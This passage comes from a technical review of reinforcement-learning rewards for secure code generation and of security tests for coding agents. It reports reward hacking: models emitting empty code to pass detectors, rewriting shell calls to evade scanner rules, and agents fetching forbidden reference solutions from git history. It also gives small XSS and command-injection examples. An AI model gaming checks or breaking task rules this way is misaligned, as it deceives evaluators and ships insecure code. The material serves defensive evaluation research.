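*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what happens when the reward ignores security. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, on short programming tasks where it is easy to write insecure code. In one version, the reward was simply the share of functional tests the code passed, with a penalty of −1 for code that wouldn't run. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that doesn't compare attempts within a group, but a reward that ignores security has the same weakness under either method.

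Yao and colleagues tested the models on held-out tasks from the datasets SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 CWE types, and SafeSQL, which covers SQL injection. They judged security with their own static-analysis detector. The table converts their published rates into numbers of solutions.

| Test tasks | Model size (parameters) | Working before training | Of these, flagged as insecure | Working after training | Of these, flagged as insecure |
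|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ (164) | 0.5 billion | 21 | 15 (71%) | 120 | 106 (88%) |
| SecCodePLT+ (164) | 3 billion | 46 | 28 (61%) | 126 | 92 (73%) |
| SecCodePLT+ (164) | 7 billion | 49 | 31 (63%) | 128 | 81 (63%) |
| SafeSQL (85) | 0.5 billion | 35 | 18 (51%) | 66 | 64 (97%) |
| SafeSQL (85) | 3 billion | 51 | 28 (55%) | 73 | 68 (93%) |
| SafeSQL (85) | 7 billion | 55 | 5 (9%) | 74 | 71 (96%) |

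The largest model's results on SecCodePLT+ are close to the constant-share case. The insecure share of its working solutions was 63% both before and after functional training. The number of working solutions that the detector flagged rose from 31 to 81, and the number it did not flag rose from 18 to 47.

On SafeSQL, the same model produced more working solutions after training, but almost all of them queried the database unsafely. The detector flagged 5 of its 55 working solutions before training and 71 of 74 afterward.

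The selection model would not have predicted this from the initial pass rates. Before training, 50 of the 75 unflagged solutions passed the functional tests, compared with 5 of the 10 flagged ones, so selection should have made the code slightly safer. But ten solutions are too few to measure a pass rate well, and overall rates can hide differences within tasks. A small advantage for insecure code could also have built up over time. If insecure solutions passed 60% of the time and secure ones 50%, the insecure share of all solutions would rise from the original 12% to the final 94% in about 26 rounds under the selection model.

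Random drift could also explain the decline, since nothing in the reward favors safe queries. But the share of SafeSQL solutions that went unflagged started between 46% and 88% for the three models and ended between 5% and 8%. Such similar endpoints look more like a consistent preference than drift. Building a query by joining pieces of text may be the easiest way to pass these tests. Yao and colleagues report the decline but don't test what caused it.

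A property that the reward ignores doesn't always get worse. Yao and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on maintainability, using a checker that looks for problems such as missing type annotations. After functional-only training, the share of clean solutions barely changed for the two larger models, moving from 14.1% to 14.6% for one and from 15.8% to 15.0% for the other. However, the share had much less room to fall because so few of the original solutions were clean.

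The detector probably raises some false alarms, because Yao and colleagues designed it to catch as many flaws as possible and it relies on rules of thumb to recognise safe input handling. False alarms might account for part of the 96%, but they can hardly explain the rise from 9%, because the same detector judged the code before and after training.

Whether the result applies to software-engineering agents is much less certain. The models were small, wrote short, self-contained programs, and were trained and tested on the same type of task. An agent fixing an issue in a repository has existing code to imitate and pass-to-pass tests that may check a few protections. Most ordinary issues also offer no such shortcut. The experiment shows that training that rewards only functionality can severely damage security, but a decline this large would be surprising on typical bug fixes.

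In another experiment, training without a vulnerability score in the reward did not seem to make a model's code less secure. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that included a vulnerability score, then repeated the training without that score. The share of solutions judged secure was 47.6% before training, 54.0% with the full reward and 48.1% without the vulnerability score.

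But in that second run, Wu and colleagues rewarded correct formatting and similarity to the model's own answer before training, for example in length, rather than passing tests. They considered unit tests too expensive to build for so many tasks. Rewarding similarity to the original model would probably leave security roughly unchanged, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on issue tests.

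Other training studies can't fill the gap because they have no comparison run rewarded only for functional correctness. Le and colleagues, for example, tried six rewards, all of which included a security score. A direct test would be to train an agent on an existing dataset such as SWE-Gym, with issue tests as the only reward, and run security tests on its patches before and after training. The test would need to include ordinary bug fixes as well as SusVibes-style features, since the effect could easily differ between them.

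## Scanners and model judges as a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to add security to the reward is to keep the issue tests and subtract a penalty when a detector finds a new weakness in the patch. The detector can be a scanner or a model judge, which is a language model that classifies code as secure or insecure.

In the previous section's example, eight attempts at the `read_attachment` bug produced three safe fixes, two fixes that allow path traversal, and three failures. Suppose a working patch earns 0.5 instead of 1 if the detector flags it. If the detector catches both flaws, the advantage is +1.15 for the safe fixes, 0 for the vulnerable ones and −1.15 for the failures, so training stops reinforcing the flaw. If the detector misses both flaws, the vulnerable patches keep the +0.77 they had without a penalty. A detector that flags all five working patches also leaves them at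 +0.77, because the advantage depends only on relative differences within the group.

The three designs below come from code generation without a repository, where a model writes a function or a short program from a prompt.

### SecureCodeRL and a security score that never changed

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems. The reward was 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a Bandit score, which was 1 for a program without findings. Because models this small rarely pass the tests, the functional score included partial credit. A program got 0.2 if it parsed, 0.4 if it ran, 0.6 if it printed anything, and up to 1 depending on how many tests it passed.

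The pilot evaluation tested four versions of the model on 20 problems each, and Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs. Every program therefore got the full 0.4 for security, and the average rewards were 0.40 or 0.41. These averages seem to include only security and passed tests, because partial credit for the 45% of the first version's programs that parsed should have raised its average to at least 0.45. The best version passed at least one test on one of its 20 problems.

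Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the security term made no difference in the pilot, and they propose a larger evaluation with more analyzers. The tasks are probably the main reason it made no difference, since a program that reads and prints numbers rarely needs a database or a shell.

Ordinary bug fixes could have the same problem. The SWE-bench scan confirmed vulnerabilities in about 0.5% of OpenHands' patches. If a detector flagged only those, about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a flagged patch, and the penalty would not change any rewards in the other groups.

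Adding the two scores also means that an empty file can outscore a working program. An empty Python file parses, runs and has no Bandit findings, so it would receive a reward of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.64. A program that passes every test but gets the worst Bandit score would receive 0.60. A safer design would give security credit only to code that passes the tests.

### SecCoderX and its defences against empty code

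In SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues replaced the scanner with a learned detector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on datasets of known vulnerabilities. They used it to train code models on 24,000 prompts, each designed to elicit code with a particular weakness. The detector is told which CWE type to look for. Removing that hint lowered its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 67.9 to 64.0.

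The comparison with the model's original answer, mentioned in the previous section, is there to stop the model from deleting code until nothing insecure is left. The full reward formula is:

```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

Security is 2 if the detector finds no weakness and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the answer has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is somewhat shorter, and −2 otherwise. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the syntax trees of the two programs, which represent their structure without the variable names. Correct formatting adds 1. The table applies the formula to four invented answers, all correctly formatted.

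| Answer | Security | Length | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

The formula discourages empty code, as intended. But it also penalizes a secure answer that needs many extra lines, scoring it below the insecure original and even below the empty answer. For a ten-line function, six lines of input checks would exceed the limit.

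Training raised the average share of solutions judged secure by 5 to 8 percentage points in the three models tested. Wu and colleagues also report an "effective safety rate", which weights each secure solution by how well it works. On CyberSecEval, where a language model judged whether the code worked, this rate rose by 3 to 5 points. On CWEval, which runs tests, it fell by 0.9 points for one model and rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for the other two. The detector seems to help, but the gains are less consistent when the evaluation runs the code.

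Removing the length term lowered the share of secure solutions by 5.7 points, almost as much as the 6.0 points lost by removing the detector's vulnerability score. Wu and colleagues suspect that the length limit helps by steering the model towards small, local fixes. Removing the similarity term made slightly more solutions secure but lowered functionality by 5.6 points.

### SRCode and rewards for individual tokens

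The first two designs give one score to a whole program, although a vulnerability may depend on a single comparison. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to direct the reward to the code that affects security. Their method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to find and repair vulnerabilities, mainly in C and C++, and then applies reinforcement learning.

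During reinforcement learning, Quan and colleagues use a much larger "teacher" model to read each program and mark the tokens that implement a protection, such as a bounds check. Each marked token receives an extra 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it also assigns a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, spread evenly over all the tokens. The penalty is spread because many vulnerabilities consist of missing code, which can't be traced to particular tokens.

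The balance between the two parts looks risky. Quan and colleagues also cap the penalty at 0.2. If the cap applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a single marked token cancels the largest possible penalty. A model could then earn more reward by writing many lines that look protective than by removing its one real flaw.

SRCode improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on every security benchmark. The table shows which parts of the method contributed. CWEval counts C and C++ solutions that work and pass security tests, and CodeLMSec reports the share of solutions in which CodeQL found no vulnerability.

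| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7 | 85.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without token rewards | 26.9 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without token rewards | 30.8 | 83.9 |
| Full SRCode | 38.5 | 88.7 |

Reinforcement learning without the token rewards made the fine-tuned model slightly worse. When Quan and colleagues applied it to the original model, CodeQL found fewer problems, but the score on CWEval, which executes tests, fell. These differences are small, though. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, in which case the full method's gain of 9.6 points would be only five tasks.

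One CWEval task shows what the token rewards may have changed. The task was to write a function that reads an array index from text and returns −1 if the index is invalid, without ending the program. The model trained without token rewards checked the index but called `exit()` when the check failed. That prevents the out-of-bounds read, but anyone who can supply a bad index can shut the program down. The SRCode model returned −1. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the training is limited by how well the teacher judges what is secure.

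### How many flaws detectors find in repository patches

An agent's patch is harder to judge than a short program because its safety may depend on code in other files. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on agent patches for 150 SWE-bench Verified issues. The flaws were induced on purpose, so accidental ones could be easier or harder to detect.

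Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the vulnerable patches that passed the issue tests, depending on which model wrote them. Bandit flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. Semgrep did better on command execution and insecure deserialization, where the patch usually calls a recognisable function, than on path traversal and denial of service.

Model judges did better than the scanners on average. They received the patch and the scanner findings, and in the strongest set-up they also received the issue text. The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts.

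| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 29.3 |
| Semgrep | 49.5 |
| Model judge with patch and scanner findings | 55.4 |
| Model judge with issue text as well | 65.9 |
| Best judge in that set-up (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 75.8 |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because between 75% and 82% of each model's patches contained the flaw. A judge that called every patch vulnerable would have been right about 78% of the time. The figures therefore mainly reflect how many flaws a detector found, and are little help in estimating how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary patches.

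Trad and colleagues also examined 600 vulnerable patches that the judges had accepted in the strongest set-up. In 359 of them, the judge treated the dangerous code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 19, it identified the danger but attributed it to poor engineering. A judge used for rewards should therefore be asked whether the patch makes the code less secure, whatever the reason.

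Scanners also make many errors on individual samples in other kinds of code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanner results with human reviews of 1,080 samples written by language models. The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure and Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of Semgrep's results and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' verdicts on individual samples. If those figures cover all the samples, random guessing with each scanner's overall proportion of secure verdicts would have matched about 52% for Semgrep and 57% for CodeQL.

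This difference matters more for a reward than for a survey. In a survey, false alarms and misses can cancel out and leave a reasonable total. A reward applies to each attempt separately, so every miss leaves insecure code unpenalized and every false alarm penalizes safe code.

### False alarms when few patches are vulnerable

False alarms are a bigger problem when real vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's working patches are vulnerable, or 100 out of 10,000. The table shows how three detectors with assumed error rates would perform.

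| Assumed detector | Vulnerable patches flagged | Safe patches flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 35% of flaws, flags 2% of safe patches | 35 | 198 | 15% |
| Finds 80% of flaws, flags 10% of safe patches | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Finds 80% of flaws, flags 55% of safe patches | 80 | 5,445 | 1.4% |

The last column is the detector's precision. More than 12 of every 13 patches the second detector penalizes are safe. To reach 50% precision while still finding 80% of the flaws, it would have to flag only about 0.8% of safe patches.

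The third detector approximates Wu and colleagues' model, assuming that half the samples in the model's test sets were vulnerable. The model's average precision on those sets was 59%, but it would fall to about 1.4% on these patches, barely above the 1% that random flagging would achieve.

A penalty with low precision can still be useful if its false alarms are random, because they would mostly average out over many attempts. The second detector would still penalize vulnerable patches eight times as often as safe ones, so the training signal would be noisy but would favor safe patches. However, a scanner's errors aren't random. The same rule fires on the same construction every time, so the agent can learn to avoid that construction whether or not it is dangerous.

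### What an agent can learn from a detector's mistakes

If a detector misses a flaw, the vulnerable patch earns full reward. If training eliminated every flaw that a scanner can detect and no others, a scanner that initially caught 35% of the flaws would report none, although the other 65% would remain.

The agent might also keep the flaw and change how it is written. This invented example runs a shell command that contains a user's text:

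```python
subprocess.run("convert " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "convert " + name])
```

Both lines let an attacker add commands through `name`. A rule that looks for `shell=True` catches only the first. Under a scanner penalty, switching to the second line would raise the reward without making the program safer. The agent wouldn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whichever version scores higher.

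Yao and colleagues saw a cruder form of gaming in early training runs. When they rewarded only code quality, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain nothing for a detector to flag. In later experiments, the smallest model trained only on the detector's verdict still had this problem: 93% of its SecCodePLT+ solutions passed the detector, but only 7% worked. Functional tests largely prevent this, because an empty patch fails them.

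Code can pass its tests and avoid the scanner's rules without becoming more secure. The closest evidence comes from prompting. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three models scanner alerts to use in revising their code, and checked security separately. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because scanners flag typical solutions, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the separate check confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

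For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one of the methods raised the share of working programs without alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and were judged secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of working programs without alerts rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share that worked and were judged secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

A language model made the security verdicts on RiskyPy. It agreed with each of two human experts a little under three-quarters of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some programs without alerts may also have contained a different weakness that the scanner had never flagged, so Lunghi and colleagues don't claim that every such case was a hidden vulnerability. They also didn't train the models, so their results show how a model responds to alerts, but not how much reinforcement learning would change that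 behavior.

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) reports vulnerabilities that Bandit and Semgrep both miss but that an exploit confirms when the code runs, and calls them "static-pass dynamic-fail". To test whether a scanner reward makes these vulnerabilities more common, researchers could train an agent against one scanner and compare how often attacks succeed on its unflagged patches before and after training.

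False alarms can teach an agent to avoid useful code. In the `read_attachment` example, suppose the detector misses both path traversal flaws and wrongly flags one of the three safe fixes. The flagged fix then has an advantage of about −0.13, while the vulnerable patches have +0.94, so training discourages the safe fix and reinforces the flaws.

Lunghi and colleagues found that models readily act on false alarms. In BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, the instructions require the server to accept connections from other machines, and one Semgrep rule flags that setting. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to give the task priority, and this made the servers unreachable. Successful attacks on the servers DeepSeek wrote fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, largely because fewer of the servers worked.

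If the reward includes issue tests, a patch that leaves the server unreachable would fail them and get no reward, so the agent would have a reason to ignore that alert. But if a false alarm concerns a feature that no test uses, the agent can raise its reward by removing the feature.

### The case for scanners

Despite these problems, scanners have a practical advantage over security tests, which somebody has to write for each task. A scanner can check any patch in a language it supports. It can also catch an unexpected flaw, such as the unrequested `mkdir` command in *SecureVibeBench*, because its rules aren't tied to one known attack.

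Wu and colleagues argue that scanners are too slow for reinforcement learning, cover too few weaknesses, and often need code that compiles. The need for compilable code matters less for software-engineering agents, because the training environment already contains a repository that can be built and tested. Speed also matters less when the test suite takes minutes to run, but the limited coverage remains a problem.

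A repository also allows scans before and after the patch. Penalizing only new findings avoids punishing the agent for old flaws and gives it no reason to delete unrelated code that the scanner flags. Requiring several scanners to agree, as Sajadi and colleagues did in the SWE-bench scan, would reduce false alarms but miss more flaws. None of these measures would help with a loosened check like the one in `read_attachment`.

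Scanner penalties look most promising for weaknesses with a recognisable pattern and a standard safe replacement. Lunghi and colleagues found that alerts helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser. SQL injection is similar because using placeholders for user input is a standard fix.

When Yao and colleagues trained their largest model on functional tests alone, only 3.5% of its solutions to the SafeSQL tasks, which cover SQL injection, both worked and passed the detector. With a reward that combined the tests and the detector, that share rose to 85.9%, with almost no loss of functionality. On the broader SecCodePLT+ tasks, the share rose from 28.7% to 61.6%.

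The same detector provided the reward and the final score, so these figures could include code that passes its rules but is still vulnerable. A real improvement is more plausible for SQL injection, because a published example from training shows the model first pasting user input into the query and later using placeholders. Running injection attacks on the trained model's solutions would show how much of the 85.9% is real.

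## What realistic security tests for coding environments require

Running an attack against a patch tests what the code does rather than how it looks, which avoids the main weakness of scanners and model judges. But security tests can have other flaws, and a reward based on a flawed test will train the agent toward the wrong behavior.

### Six requirements

An invented example is enough to illustrate all six. A website displays readers' comments, and a function called `render_comment()` turns each comment into HTML. If the function copies the text unchanged, anyone can post a comment containing a `<script>` element, and the script will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. This is cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The developers fixed it by escaping the angle brackets, so that browsers show the tag as ordinary text. Here are two possible tests for the fix:

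```python
def test_exact_text():
    html = render_comment("<script>alert(1)</script>")
    assert html == "<p>&lt;script&gt;alert(1)&lt;/script&gt;</p>"

def test_no_script_element():
    html = render_comment("<script>alert(1)</script>")
    page = BeautifulSoup(html, "html.parser")
    assert page.find("script") is None
```

The first test compares the output with the exact text that the developers' fix produces. The second parses the HTML and fails if it contains a script element.

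A security test usually needs more than one input to detect a flaw reliably. For example, a test that posts `<script>` and checks that the tag is gone would fail on the original code, but a patch that simply deletes the text `<script>` would pass and still be vulnerable. An attacker could post `<scr<script>ipt>`, which becomes `<script>` once the middle is deleted, or use an image tag with an `onerror` attribute, which runs code without any script element.

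The tests also have to accept any secure implementation. A patch that completely removes script elements protects readers as well as escaping does, and so does one that writes the brackets as `&#60;` and `&#62;`. Both patches fail `test_exact_text`, so a reward based on that test would penalize secure patches.

Test results have to be reproducible and read correctly. In the *AuraForge* study, Wang and colleagues graded 3,190 agent attempts twice. For 351 of them, the project's own functional tests failed in one of the two runs. In 36 cases, the grading software recorded a pass although a security test had failed, mostly because it misread the test runner's summary.

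The tests and the developers' fix must stay hidden from the agent while it works. An agent that can read `test_no_script_element` could block only the comment used in that test, and an agent that can read the fix can copy it without working out what was dangerous.

Grading needs a fresh environment, because the agent may have edited test files or left old build output behind. In JavaScript and TypeScript projects, tests often run on compiled code, so without a rebuild they may test the program as it was before the patch.

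Finally, security tests need accompanying functional tests. A `render_comment()` that always returns an empty string would pass the second test because its output contains no script element. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues designed SecPass to require passing both kinds of test.

### How AuraForge writes its tests

The tests that developers commit with security fixes are a limited source, because many fixes come without any and those that exist often resemble `test_exact_text`. AuraForge, the pipeline behind the AuraGym training tasks, uses language models to write new tests. It splits the work between two agents so that the one describing the attack hasn't seen the code.

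The first agent reads the public record of the vulnerability, meaning its entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities and any security advisories. It can search the web but has no access to the repository. From this it writes a structured description of what has to remain true. For the comment example, the description might look like this:

| Part of the description | Comment example |
|---|---|
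| Security invariant | A comment never runs code in a reader's browser |
| Attack surface | The text of a comment |
| Attack variants | A script element, a tag hidden inside another tag, an image with `onerror`, a link that starts with `javascript:` |
| Observable effect | The page contains an element or attribute that would run |
| Differences that don't matter | Whether the function escapes, removes or refuses the dangerous text |

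The agent must also explain why each statement is about the attack and not one particular way of stopping it. The description lists no defences, because naming one would steer the tests towards it.

The second agent works inside the task's environment, with the vulnerable version of the code. It writes tests that try every attack variant and check whether the attack succeeds. It also has the developers' fix as a patch that it can apply and remove, to confirm that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The agent is told to use the fix only for this check, but it can still copy details of the fix into a test, and a few of the resulting tests depend on such details.

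To be reproducible, the tests can't use the network or depend on the order in which they run, and any random inputs need a fixed seed and a limit. If the vulnerability makes the program hang, the test must time out and report a failed assertion. A missing package or a failed import never counts as evidence about security. An agent that can't meet these requirements submits nothing, and Wang and colleagues drop the task.

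AuraForge then discards all the agent's changes except new test files, and runs the tests on the vulnerable and fixed versions in fresh environments. It accepts the tests only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. As on SusVibes, passing this check doesn't rule out false alarms, because `test_exact_text` would pass it too.

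### Measuring the false alarms

To measure how often the tests reject secure code, Wang and colleagues used solutions that two agents wrote for 347 tasks with security tests from both the developers and AuraForge. They kept the 2,450 solutions that passed the functional tests and ran both sets of security tests on each.

The two sets of tests gave the same verdict on 2,271 solutions, and Wang and colleagues took that verdict as correct. For the other 179, a model judge (Claude Opus) researched the vulnerability and wrote its own attack. It confirmed that the attack worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one, then tried it on the agent's solution. The judge wasn't told which tests came from which source. The researchers checked 33 of its rulings by hand and overturned two.

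| Source of the tests | Secure solutions rejected (of 635) | Vulnerable solutions accepted (of 1,815) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 106 (16.7%) | 30 (1.7%) |
| AuraForge | 18 (2.8%) | 25 (1.4%) |

False alarms fell from 16.7% with the developers' tests to 2.8% with AuraForge's. The headline figure of an 83.23% cut comes from dividing these rounded percentages, and the raw counts give 83.0%. The 95% intervals are 12.0% to 22.0% for the developers' tests and 1.0% to 5.0% for AuraForge's, so the improvement is clear, but its exact size is uncertain.

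A bigger uncertainty comes from assuming that the two sets are right whenever they agree. If both reject a secure solution, the study labels it vulnerable and counts no false alarm for either set. Both sets rejected 1,760 solutions. If 5% of those were secure, the false-alarm rates would be about 27% and 15%, and the reduction in false alarms would shrink from 83% to 45%. Checking a sample of the 1,760 would be the simplest way to settle this, but nobody has done it.

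Most of the false alarms from the developers' tests (68 of 106) came from tests that require some detail of the original fix. For example, the machine-learning library Keras has a safe mode that is supposed to stop downloaded models from running code, but one type of model could still do so. The developers' test loads a harmless model and requires an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution". One agent refused to load the model but worded the error differently, and another loaded it through a restricted loader that blocks unexpected code. Both solutions failed the developers' test but passed AuraForge's, which plants code in the model file and checks whether it runs.

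These errors also cluster by task. Of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the developers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33, and AuraForge's tests did so on 4. An agent training on such a task could never earn the security reward with its own solution.

Checking for the attack's effect explains only part of the difference. On the 82 tasks where both sets of tests mostly checked for it, the developers' tests still rejected 12.7% of the secure solutions, compared with 3.1% for AuraForge's, because a single fixed value in an otherwise good test is enough to fail a secure patch. This comparison used the developers' original tests. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the SusVibes tests that had this fault, so the false-alarm rate in SusVibes is probably lower.

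### What the tests miss

The two kinds of test missed about the same number of vulnerable solutions, but for different reasons. Of the 30 misses by the developers' tests, 23 came from trying only one input or one path through the code.

In the error-monitoring service Sentry, a user can link a company login to an existing account. The original code didn't check whether the person confirming the link owned the account. Four agent solutions checked only that somebody was logged in. The developers' test sends the confirmation from a logged-out browser, so all four passed. AuraForge's tests also send it while logged in as a different user, and in those tests the attacker took over the victim's account every time.

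AuraForge's own misses more often came from tests that could not observe the flaw (14 of 25). Some of these tests replaced part of the program with a simplified stand-in, so the vulnerable step never ran. Nine of the 14 were in one repository whose code calls outside services, where stand-ins are hard to avoid without a network.

How often tests miss a flaw also depends on its type. AuraForge's tests caught every vulnerable solution to the injection and cross-site scripting tasks, but accepted 8 of 189 vulnerable solutions to path traversal and related file-access tasks. The developers' tests accepted only 2 on those file-access tasks. A traversal attack may depend on the exact separator or encoding in a file name.

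### Keeping the reference solution out of reach

An agent can pass even good tests by finding the reference solution instead of solving the task. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs from 26 combinations of agent and model. The environments contained the repository's history and had network access, but the prompt prohibited looking up the reference solution. A rule-based scan flagged about a quarter of the runs, and a language model then read each flagged run to check whether the agent had obtained the solution.

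Agents did so in 16% of runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Most of them found it in the git history.

| Where agents found the solution | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Git history | Delete the history and supply the repository as a single commit |
| Copies on disk, such as installed packages and build output | Remove them from the environment |
| Code-hosting websites | Block download commands while the agent works |
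| Package managers, by installing the fixed version | Block those commands too |

Hiding only the commits that contain the solution didn't work, because a feature usually develops over many commits and agents kept using the rest. Copies of the fixed code on disk are easier to overlook. Builders of these environments often install the fixed version first, so that everything compiles, and then roll back only the source files. This leaves the fixed code in the installed package or a download cache. To find such copies, Wang and colleagues compare every file in the environment with the fixed code. They then remove the copies and rerun the tests to make sure the task still works.

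Retrieval can also make an agent look less secure. The history from before a security fix contains the vulnerable version of the feature, and an agent that copies it will pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. The audit counted retrievals but did not measure their effect on the scores, so it is unclear how much published SusVibes results would change.

Blocking commands is weaker than cutting off the network, because a script the agent writes could download a file without using a blocked command. Neither measure stops a model from reproducing a fix from its training data. For their JavaScript and TypeScript test set, Wang and colleagues mostly chose vulnerabilities fixed in 2026 (69 of 82 tasks), which reduces this risk.

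### Nine factors that change the score

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) lists nine features of an evaluation that can change an agent's score without any change in the model. This is the Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs that Help Net Security reported on. The researchers tested some of these features in controlled experiments and found others by tracing individual failures.

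| Factor | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Build and test instructions in the prompt | The share of C and C++ crashes stopped rose from 72% to 92% |
| Internet access | An agent fetched the developers' fix and followed it |
| File permissions | An agent with full access read the fix in the evaluation's own files |
| Time limits and hidden behaviour of the agent software | Each shell command waited about two minutes for a second model that nobody had configured |
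| Tests written by the agent | They can clash with the developers' tests, in up to about 32% of cases in one run |
| What counts as success | Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 narrowed the gap between crashes stopped and developers' tests passed only from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points |
| Form of the crash example | A readable Go program raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, while a binary file made no difference in C and C++ |
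| History left in the source code | An agent found an earlier commit with the same change as the fix |
| Balance of languages | Build instructions made a large difference in C and C++ but little in Go and Rust |

Some of these effects rest on few cases. The 20-point gain from build instructions amounts to a net five tasks out of 25, with one run per condition, so it could be due to chance. For the leaks and clashes, however, a single trace is enough to prove that the problem exists.

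Le and colleagues also surveyed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. None of the five used with agents deals with all nine factors, and none of the 13 cuts off the network itself. The remedies Le and colleagues propose overlap with AuraForge's. The agent and the grading software should have separate files, and the grader should restore any test file the agent edited before adding its own tests. If the grader can't install a test, that should count as an evaluation error, not a failed patch. Otherwise, an agent may lose its reward because it added a regression test.

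The two studies differ on developers' tests. Le and colleagues recommend them as an inexpensive, informative measure, while the AuraForge comparison shows that these tests often reject secure code. One of their examples suggests how to reconcile the two findings. PHP's `range()` function crashed when given a number and an array. One possible patch raises an error for every mixed pair of types, which stops the crash but also breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' test therefore rejects the patch for a functional fault, not a security one.

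A patch that fails the developers' tests may be insecure, break a feature, or merely differ from the original fix. With Opus 4.7, 33 patches stopped the crash but failed the developers' tests. If those tests wrongly reject good patches at the 16.7% rate from the AuraForge comparison, about 14 of the 33 would be good patches. The languages and bugs differ, so this is only a rough estimate. It makes sense for a training environment to keep the developers' expectations about features in the functional tests and to judge security by whether attacks work.

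### Flaws that nobody has identified in advance

All the security tests described so far start from a known vulnerability. An ordinary bug fix has no advisory to read and no vulnerable version to test against, and the patch could introduce any type of vulnerability in any part of the code it affects. AuraForge's method doesn't apply directly to a request to allow subfolders in `read_attachment`, because its first agent would have no known vulnerability to research.

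The code before the patch is a useful substitute. Any attack that fails on the old version and succeeds on the new one reveals a regression, but finding such an attack is difficult. Four approaches could help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Tests for rules that should always hold

Some security rules apply to a project regardless of the task. For example, only an account's owner may link a new login to it, and a download function must never return files from outside its folder. One set of tests for these rules can run on every patch. For `read_attachment`, the test would put a random marker in a file outside the attachments folder, request that file under many different names, and fail if any response contained the marker. This would catch the patch that only adds a slash, even though the patch's author was thinking about subfolders, not attacks.

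The AuraForge results suggest that models can write accurate tests of this kind when the attack is known. On authentication and authorization tasks, its tests accepted 3 of 420 vulnerable solutions and rejected 4 of 75 secure ones. The comparison didn't test whether a model could list a project's important rules without an advisory.

The amount of work depends on how many tasks share a project. SWE-Gym has about 220 tasks per project, so a set of rules for each of its 11 projects would cover the whole dataset. AuraGym has only about two tasks per project, so writing rules for each project would take almost as much work as writing tests for each task. The easiest first step is to run all of a project's existing security-related tests, including those in files that SWE-bench would skip.

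There is no historical pair of vulnerable and fixed versions to validate these tests against, so one option is to remove a protection on purpose and confirm that a test fails. The rules a test enforces can also change legitimately. If an issue asks for managers to see their team's files, a test that forbids it has to change too.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer can try inputs that no one anticipated, but it needs a way to detect when one causes harm. In C and C++, a sanitizer can detect memory errors, but not a missing permission check, where the program returns a page that the user shouldn't see. Fuzzing therefore covers ordinary Python bug fixes poorly unless it is combined with a check for whether an attack has worked, such as the marker test for `read_attachment`.

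Computing time is the other limit. Shen and colleagues could test every agent's patch by replaying the inputs from PatchBench's 20-minute fuzzing runs. Replaying takes little computing time, but inputs generated beforehand may never reach code that a new patch adds. Fuzzing each patch in a group of eight attempts for 20 minutes would take 2 hours and 40 minutes of machine time, although the eight could run in parallel. Random inputs also make rewards less reproducible, so a training environment would need fixed seeds and a fixed number of inputs.

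### Comparing behaviour before and after

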